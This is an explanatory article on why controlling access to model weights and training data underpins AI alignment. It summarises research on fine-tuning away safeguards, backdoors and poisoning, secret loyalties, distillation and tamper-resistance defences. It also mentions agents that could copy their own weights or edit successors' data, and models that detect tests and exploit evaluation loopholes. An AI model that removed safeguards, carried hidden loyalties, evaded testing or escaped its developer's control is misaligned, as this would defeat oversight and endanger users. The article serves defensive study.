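# Access control over model weights and training data as a condition for AI alignment

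## What are weights, training data and fine-tuning access, and who can reach them?

Access control over model weights and training data is the set of rules and mechanisms an AI developer uses to decide who may read, run or change the parts of a model, and to record what they did. The techniques come from ordinary information security, where banks and hospitals use them for accounts and patient files. They matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because developers train the intended behaviour into a model, and further training can remove it.

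Developers train a neural network, a large arrangement of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, set by a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes, so that over billions or trillions of examples the network learns patterns that nobody wrote down as instructions. The finished weights therefore make up most of the model. Anyone who has them, along with the architecture (the plan of how the units connect, which is simple enough for an engineer to memorize) and some computing power, can run the model or train it further on machines unknown to the developer.

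*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making weights with the cost of using them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Both models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights take up terabytes, and shops sell hard drives of that size.

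### From raw data to finished weights

Developers disclose little about their training pipelines, so an outsider has to piece together who holds which permission at each step. In the first step, software collects text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and developers and data workers then clean, sort and label the material. The engineers who write the filters, the contractors who do the labelling and the firms that sell ready-made datasets can all change what goes in. Anyone with a website can too, in a way, because a page that the software collects may end up in the training set. RAND said it concentrated on weights rather than data partly because a developer does not have exclusive control over data from public sources and commercial sellers.

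Pretraining needs more computing power than any other stage, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips processing the data for weeks or months. Researchers choose the settings, engineers write the training code, and whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the machines. Some developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, whose employees could then have access too. Software suppliers may also gain access, because training code uses many outside packages, and each package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it.

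During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crash does not erase all the progress so far. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final model, and every checkpoint is another file to guard. Researchers also want copies for their experiments. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though Thiergart expected developers to move them back to the data centres.

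Pretraining yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it that behaviour, and developers do much of their alignment work at this stage. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some answers and penalises others. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the scores come from human raters' preferences, so raters can influence the weights without having access to them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, accordingly includes feedback datasets and reward functions among the things to lock down and track by version.

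Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many teams work on data, pretraining and post-training, and that many individuals have access to the weights as a result. It also identifies the post-trained weights as an attacker's most likely first target.

### From finished weights to a public service

Before release, the company's own testers examine the model, sometimes with outside evaluators. Evaluators can test more if they have more access than an ordinary customer, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that wider access can raise the risk of leaks, and that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Technical, legal and physical safeguards can lower that risk if the company has staff with the time and experience to set them up.

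The developer then builds a service around the model. The service places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change how the model behaves for every user at once, without retraining the model or editing its weights. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the prompt.

Customers send questions through a website or an API (a channel through which one program uses another) and get answers back. They are meant to be able to run the model but not read or change it. RAND lists two ways to steal a model through this kind of access. Extraction works out the weights from a great many answers, and distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how hard extraction is, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

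Some developers also sell fine-tuning access. The customer uploads examples, the developer's machines train a version of the model on them, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. Control is looser in an on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines and the developer lets a copy of the weights leave its buildings. A developer that publishes its weights for download can no longer control who has access to them.

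AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, need their own permissions at many of these steps. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of Cherny's code contributions in December 2025 (cited in Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). An agent that may edit training code has, in effect, an engineer's access. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show users material they have no right to see. Agents may also act against the developer on their own, and Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents as a class of attacker alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. A powerful unreleased model also adds to what human insiders can do, and *Risk Reporting for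 Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as one of the two main threats from such models.

Security specialists seem to think the agents' permissions still need work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Permission rules for agents ranked third, behind a national deterrence strategy and the sharing of incident reports. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the people consulted.

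### How access control works

When a researcher tries to copy a checkpoint to another set of machines, the system first authenticates them by checking that they own the account, using a password and preferably a second proof such as a physical security key. The next step is authorisation, in which the system checks what that account is allowed to do. The account may have permission to run the checkpoint but not to copy it. Permissions are usually set under a policy of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Google DeepMind's version adds a time limit, so that access ends when it is no longer needed.

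The most sensitive actions should require multi-party authorisation, which holds a request until two or more people have approved it. RAND warns that nobody must be able to bypass this rule, whether through a "force submit" feature in the software or by reaching the files without the approval tool. The system also records the account, file and time. These logs do not stop a theft as it happens, but they let someone notice and trace it afterwards, provided the thief cannot alter them. RAND therefore asks for logs that can be added to but not edited.

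Least privilege matters because the risk of a leak depends on how many people have access as well as how trustworthy each one is. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, gave an example in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent (Nevo said 37). With ten such employees it would be 82 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, though Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in 50 people. The assumption of independence is weaker. Colleagues share grievances and loyalties, so leakers would tend to cluster, and the calculation therefore overstates the risk somewhat. Even so, clustering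 would not make it safe to give hundreds of employees read access.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Permission to read and permission to change expose a model to different harms. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies the weights or data without permission. A thief who downloads the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original model unchanged. Integrity means that nobody changes the model, its data or its infrastructure in secret or without permission. Someone who plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, breaches integrity even if no weights or data are stolen. Security textbooks add availability, which means keeping the service running. Banerjee and Aarne think companies already have enough commercial incentive to protect it.

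A breach of confidentiality can enable a breach of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence operatives in 2028 stealing the credentials of engineers at an AI company and using them to study how the company filters its training data. The operatives then fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent learns from this material and writes exploitable bugs whenever it detects signs of American software. The operatives never edit the weights or the company's own copy of the data. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, would not stop them from poisoning the repositories.

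### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the vocabulary for how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND classified attackers by the resources available to a single operation, which it called operational capacity (OC), and matched each class with a security level (SL), the protection a system needs to withstand attackers of that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026, and the table summarizes them.

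| Attackers | What one operation can draw on | Who might run it | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means and real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
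| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable nation-states, a handful of times | SL5 |

Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes above it in the table, and budgets grow a millionfold from the first class to the last. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all attackers in the matching class, but it is less confident about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

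RAND's security levels include protection against insiders only from SL3 up. A developer that truthfully reports SL2 has therefore made no claim about defending against its own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because the two threats call for comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. The threats are also linked in practice, because an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials can be hard to distinguish from that employee.

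RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Ways | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the victim has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another, less protected copy |
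| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distilling the model through its own answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will plug it in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that holds the developer's data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing someone with access |

RAND found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority of these attacks, mostly against targets other than AI companies. Its estimates of who could carry out each attack are less certain because they are rough averages of expert opinion. They suggest that eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible for states but not for OC1 to OC3 attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. The experts agreed more about what weaker attackers could do than about what stronger ones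 could.

All 38 attacks on RAND's list are routes to theft. RAND left out the poisoning of training data because it considered poisoning unlikely to form part of a theft, and it put the protection of a model's integrity outside its scope. Later work extended RAND's scale but still didn't cover integrity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how that goes into building models. Their list of 44 attacks includes poisoning, but as a way to extract those insights. Banerjee and Aarne found that nobody had mapped the threats to integrity or defined levels of protection against them. A developer can therefore reach a high level on RAND's scale without establishing whether anyone has tampered with the model.

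## Why would alignment depend on access control?

The claim that alignment depends on access control rests on four premises:

1. Evidence that a model is safe concerns one particular set of weights, running under particular instructions.
2. Someone with write access can change the model's behaviour cheaply.
3. Testing after the change may miss it.
4. A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring, and the thief can retrain it.

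The conclusion is that a developer's safety claims hold only while the developer controls who copies and changes the model. The premises are fairly modest, but it is harder to say how much they prove.

### The four premises

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by running it and looking at its answers. The results are evidence about the weights and system prompt used in the test. If an engineer then trains the model on another thousand examples, the old results are still some evidence about how it behaves, but how much depends on what the extra training changed, and the number of examples doesn't show that. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one assumes that nothing important changed in between. Without access control, it also assumes that nobody who could reach the files altered them in a way that matters.

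That bet would be safer if models were hard to change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. The researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so they needed only an ordinary customer account. The huge cost of pretraining doesn't prevent such attacks, because the attacker keeps the model's capabilities and changes only what it will do with them. But the experiment dealt only with removing safeguards, which is probably much easier than making a model secretly favour one person across every kind of task.

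Testers can miss such changes if they don't know what to look for. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so a tester has to guess the trigger or find it by luck. Tests are also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. That finding was about models as developers made them, but an attacker could use the same weakness by training a model to misbehave only when it does not seem to be under test.

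The worse a developer's tests are at detecting tampering, the more its confidence in a model has to come from knowing who touched the files. Let q be the chance that someone has tampered with the model, and d the chance that the tests would catch the tampering. If an untampered model always passes, the chance of tampering after a clean result is q(1 − d)/(1 − qd). If q is 10 per cent and the tests catch half of all tampering, a clean result leaves a 5.3 per cent chance that someone changed the model. If access control cuts q to 1 per cent, the same tests leave a 0.5 per cent chance. For a well-hidden backdoor, d may be close to zero. The chance of tampering then stays close to q, and the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result. These numbers are invented, and no developer knows its own q or d.

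The premise about stolen copies concerns use that the developer can't monitor. A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced fraudulent accounts to specific researchers at a rival firm through the metadata on their requests. Someone running stolen weights sends the developer no requests to trace. Gomes points out that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, without monitoring by a cloud provider. A leading model needs data-centre chips, which not every thief would have, but a group capable of stealing the model could probably get them.

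### Needed for what?

"Prerequisite" can mean three different things here, and the premises do not support them equally.

A model can behave well even if nobody controls access to it, so alignment does not literally depend on access control. Training shapes the weights in the same way whether or not access to them is restricted, and a model that anyone can download may behave well for most of the people who download it. Access control affects behaviour only when someone interferes, for instance by poisoning the data before training ends, in which case the developer never had a well-behaved model to protect.

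A separate claim is that without access control, nobody can *know* that the model behaves well. The premises about evidence and testing support this claim quite strongly. Test results from March are a guide to the model running in June only if there is some reason to think it is the same model, or if someone has tested it again with tests good enough to find a hidden change. This knowledge requires the integrity of the weights but not their confidentiality. A developer could publish its weights together with their hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Every user could then check that they had the copy the developer tested, so openness helps here, if anything.

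Finally, access control might be what keeps a well-behaved model well behaved, since retraining a model is cheap. How much control is needed depends on which copies the developer wants to keep well behaved. Theft doesn't alter the copy that serves the developer's customers, so that copy only needs protection from being changed. To keep every copy well behaved, along with everything anyone later trains from it, the developer also has to prevent copying, which it can't do if it publishes the weights.

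"Prerequisite" is a little too absolute, even in the senses that the premises support. An unguarded model may never be attacked and so may stay as it was, but the developer has no basis for promising that it will.

### Why stopping theft is not enough

Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks the attention to theft has left a gap, because a developer could prevent any theft of its weights and still release a model that somebody had altered.

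Banerjee divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which gives it behaviour that the attacker wants. Sabotage is somewhat easier to detect, because benchmark scores would usually fall. A steady political slant is also fairly easy to find, since testers can keep asking political questions. Backdoors are harder to find, but a trigger common enough to give the attacker wide reach also gives testers many chances to set it off, while an obscure trigger that is easier to hide affects almost nobody. Banerjee therefore doubts that the broad backdoor in the 2028 scenario, in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent, would get through testing. Banerjee would worry more about operatives who chose an obscure trigger and then planted it in code they had already broken into.

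The most severe threat on Banerjee's list is a secret loyalty, a model's concealed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group without needing a trigger. Banerjee judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but expected them to gain both soon. The danger depends on the assumptions that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that the disposition's presence is hard to prove. Banerjee finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain about them.

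If an attacker can reliably train a secret loyalty into a model, a developer can presumably use the same methods to train good behaviour into it. Secret loyalties are therefore most dangerous when alignment training works, and much of the remaining problem is then controlling who does the training. If training cannot reliably instil anything, secret loyalties are a smaller threat, but the developer has an alignment problem that access control cannot solve.

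Controls against theft do little about any of this because they look for data leaving the developer's systems, not poisoned data entering them. Banerjee thinks the training data matters most. An attacker who plants text on the web cannot tell whether it will survive the developer's filters, and later training may remove its effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it takes inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters. Someone with access to the deployment machines could instead replace the approved weights with a set trained elsewhere, so Banerjee wants developers to check the running weights regularly against a reference hash. Crude edits to the weights should be easy to spot, since developers record how well each checkpoint performs and damage would show up as a sudden drop, but Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped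 that check.

Protecting the data would also make testing more effective. Banerjee suggests that a developer that can prove nobody has altered its stored training data could run the whole dataset back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which could expose both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the testers might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. If the test worked, controlling who can edit the data would raise d in the formula as well as lowering q.

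There are few real-world examples, and the accounts of them are somewhat unclear. Banerjee cites Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its training data contained so many posts by Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes prompts that defeat safeguards, that a prompt containing little more than Pliny's name switched the safeguards off. Banerjee describes this as an accident. Banerjee and Aarne's joint report instead describes Pliny backdooring DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. These could be two incidents or two versions of one. If either account is right, public text has become a working trigger in a released model, though neither account involves anything like a secret loyalty.

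### A stolen model stays aligned until someone changes it

Copying a model's weights does not change them, so a stolen copy run without modification has been trained to refuse the same requests as the original. A company that stole the weights to get a cheap coding assistant might have no reason to modify them. One could conclude that theft is a commercial loss, and perhaps a strategic one, but does not affect alignment.

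This is correct at the moment of the theft, but afterwards the thief makes every decision that the developer used to make. The thief writes the system prompt and can run the model without the developer's filters. Retraining costs so little that a thief who wants to do it can. A spy agency that stole a model to write malware would be unlikely to give up because the model refused. The developer also cannot take the copy back or fix flaws discovered later.

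Alignment that survived retraining would be a better answer to theft than any access control. Researchers have tried to build it, but Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen training examples can still remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

### A well-guarded model may still be misaligned

Access control preserves whatever the developer trained, including mistakes. If a model has learned to deceive its testers, even perfect security leaves it deceptive. This objection stands, but defenders of access control don't really need to answer it. They claim that access control is necessary for alignment, and the four premises don't imply that it is sufficient.

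A stronger version of the objection is that security can interfere with alignment. For example, outside evaluators need access, but granting it increases the risk of a leak. A developer could also use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. And access rules offer little protection against the people who write them, because an executive who orders a harmful change may already have all the required approval.

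The permissions that restrict employees also restrict a misaligned model. An agent cannot copy its own weights elsewhere, or edit its successor's training data, unless it has or can get permission to do so. A developer that grants only the permissions a task requires makes both harder, even if it knows nothing about the agent's goals. Banerjee and Aarne include AI control among their defences. In this approach, the developer accepts that it may never be certain about a model and instead monitors it in use to block harmful actions. This monitoring applies whether an attacker planted the behaviour or the training went wrong. But it works only on copies that the developer runs, which is another reason to prevent theft.

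### Open-weight models trail closed ones by months

Preventing theft is less useful if people can soon download an equally good model for free. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) interpreted the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities from people who would misuse them, and he agreed that they can't.

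The gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight scores on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached them. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability and gives a separate figure for hacking in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to train on.

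| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 (published in May) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
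| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The wider gap on private benchmarks suggests that public scores somewhat overstate how capable the open models are. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a thief would presumably want those models most. Even so, the lag is short, and in hacking it has shrunk. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

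Those months are useful mainly because they give defenders time to prepare. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that a narrower gap leaves less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If attackers stole a leading model on the day of its release, defenders would lose the whole lead. Each model therefore has to stay confidential until open models catch up, after which a thief would gain much less from stealing it.

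By then the capability is widely available, possibly without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology, and it refused none of the dangerous tasks in the test.

Gomes goes further, arguing that restriction can backfire. Countries and companies without large data centres may turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or unapproved tools, with very little oversight. Gomes would prefer to let the weights circulate and build safeguards into the chips, which could then report what they were running. Much of the evidence concerns the evasion of chip export controls, but Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected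 or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. All of this is much more relevant to whether governments should forbid open releases than to whether a company should secure its own servers.

An equally capable model that anyone can download also does not remove the need to protect a closed model's integrity. A bank that uses the closed model still needs to know that nobody has altered it.

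### Rivals can imitate a model from its answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI think distillation is part of the reason Chinese open-weight models stay so close to American ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American models. Distillation of this kind bypasses every control on the weights. Developers have to send answers to paying customers, and an egress limit meant to stop terabytes of weights would let ordinary text through.

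In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Also in February, Just Security reports, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two Alibaba figures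 cover overlapping periods, so they cannot simply be added together.

These allegations come from competitors and the competitors' own government. Anthropic says its evidence includes matching IP addresses and request metadata, but it has not published the underlying records. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a piece for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects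 to competitors using it on Claude, through fake accounts and against its terms of service.

One reply is that access control can cover the service sold to customers as well as the weights. Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often exploited, such as those for education and security research. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that such measures will achieve much. A grey market sells access to American models in China for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Its middlemen forge identity documents and, where that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass the checks in person. Some also sell conversation logs to model makers. Uren thinks the now-abandoned export controls on Anthropic's strongest models would probably have stopped distillation, but only because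 they kept practically everyone out. If Uren is right, a developer that sells access widely can slow imitation but is unlikely to prevent it.

A distilled model has its own weights, so the original developer's test results do not apply to it. Anthropic argues that such a model is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since whoever trains the imitation chooses which answers to copy, but Anthropic reports no test of it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals fits the claim, and its developer, Z.ai, is one of the six companies that the agencies accuse. However, Z.ai may never have trained the model to refuse. Distillation creates another model that may be unsafe, but it does not give the rival write access to the original's weights, so customers of the original can rely on its tests as much as before.

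Some countermeasures against distillation could weaken the assurance that customers are using the model the developer tested. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that those answers are less useful for training another model. This would not count as a breach of integrity, because the developer would have approved the change. But the developer's published test results would not describe the altered answers, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would unknowingly be using a deliberately worsened model.

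## How little access is enough to change what a model does?

The case for access control depends on two assumptions, that someone with a little write access can change a model and that testers may then miss the change. Researchers have tested both, mostly on small models. How much access an attacker needs depends heavily on the attacker's goal. A few dozen examples can train a model to stop refusing requests. Installing a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense took 250 documents. The first published secret loyalties were narrow, and instilling them took about 60,000 training conversations.

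### Fine-tuning away the safeguards

Qi and colleagues ran the ten-example experiment in 2023 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date. Gomes notes that the method also worked on Llama 2, which anyone could download. The weakness therefore lay in fine-tuning itself rather than in one company's service.

Newer models have not proved much harder to alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results would be misleading, because clumsy retraining can leave a model that agrees to anything but is too damaged to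 be useful. When the researchers lifted the limit, one model's test score fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

Researchers then asked the altered models harmful questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that affected it most. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Tampering accounts for only part of these scores, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before it was altered. In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

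People without research training can download models whose safeguards have already been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, said in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also reported removing the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures come from the tool's creator, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people used the models for harm.

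Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, as a developer might when adapting a model for ordinary work, and the models became more willing to answer harmful questions. The effect was much smaller than that of a deliberate attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing explicit about values. The models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, as Banerjee recounts in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite a follow-up in which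 a backdoor emerged from training examples that were each harmless when read alone.

Emergent misalignment gives developers a reason to restrict fine-tuning access even among trusted employees, because an engineer working on one skill could change how the model behaves elsewhere. It can also hinder attackers. Banerjee imagines an attacker who tries to make a model subtly favour Kim Jong Un but gets one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which testers would notice. But Banerjee sees little evidence that this problem will hold attackers back for long, and the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built did stay narrow.

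### How well does screening of customers' training data work?

A provider that sells fine-tuning access can inspect the examples a customer uploads before training on them, which should stop the crudest attacks. Hossain and colleagues report, however, that attackers can write training data that does not trigger the provider's moderation, for example by hiding the harmful behaviour behind a backdoor or by mixing a small share of harmful examples into a large harmless set. Screening also fails when harmless data weakens the safeguards by accident, because the data contains nothing to flag.

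An experiment called Phantom Transfer is more worrying for anyone who relies on inspecting training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how Draganov and colleagues told one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country, then fine-tuned other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the remaining text. Those models favoured the United Kingdom. The attack still worked when a separate model paraphrased every example, and even against a judge model that knew how the attack operated and what to look for. The researchers could not identify what in the data carried the preference.

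GPT-4.1's weights are not public, so the researchers presumably trained it through the same service that customers use. The trait they planted was mild. When asked for its favourite country, the model named the United Kingdom. Nobody has shown that the same method can plant a complicated goal, but the result does show that a provider cannot rule out planted traits in a customer's model by checking the training examples one at a time. The provider should also test the trained model.

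A provider that offers fine-tuning access still keeps the model and controls the training. Hossain and colleagues describe two kinds of defence that depend on this control: some adjust the fine-tuning process while it runs, and others repair the model afterwards. A customer with fine-tuning access is therefore much less dangerous than someone who holds the weights. It is hard to say how much less, because these experiments show that some attacks get past screening but don't measure what share of malicious uploads a provider stops.

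### Can training make a model resist tampering?

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gave a discouraging account of attempts to build safeguards that survive retraining. The institute said that retraining on dozens of examples could undo a model's safeguards within minutes, even in models that developers had specially trained to resist tampering.

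Results from 2026 are not much better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models and attacked them all.

| Defence | Result after malicious tampering |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of an undefended model, on the two models compared |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Harmfulness of 0.70 or more on the Llama models, whose knowledge scores the defence had already cut from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
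| TAR | Average harmfulness down from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two |

Some of these methods had looked far stronger in the papers that introduced them. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best defences lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Researchers who test their own defence can easily choose an attack that it happens to survive.

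The defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and to data that was only 2 per cent harmful, and they tuned the defences for that attack. Booster then cut the harmfulness score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. Someone who has stolen the weights faces no such limits, but a provider could impose similar ones on its customers by capping the length of training and screening out most of the harmful data. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be useful alongside access control, though not as a replacement for it.

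A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous information in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the training data never covered the subject, the attacker has to teach it to the model. Researchers from Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute built models this way, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) describes the method as especially valuable in areas such as research on biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering was over ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. *TamperBench* did not test data filtering.

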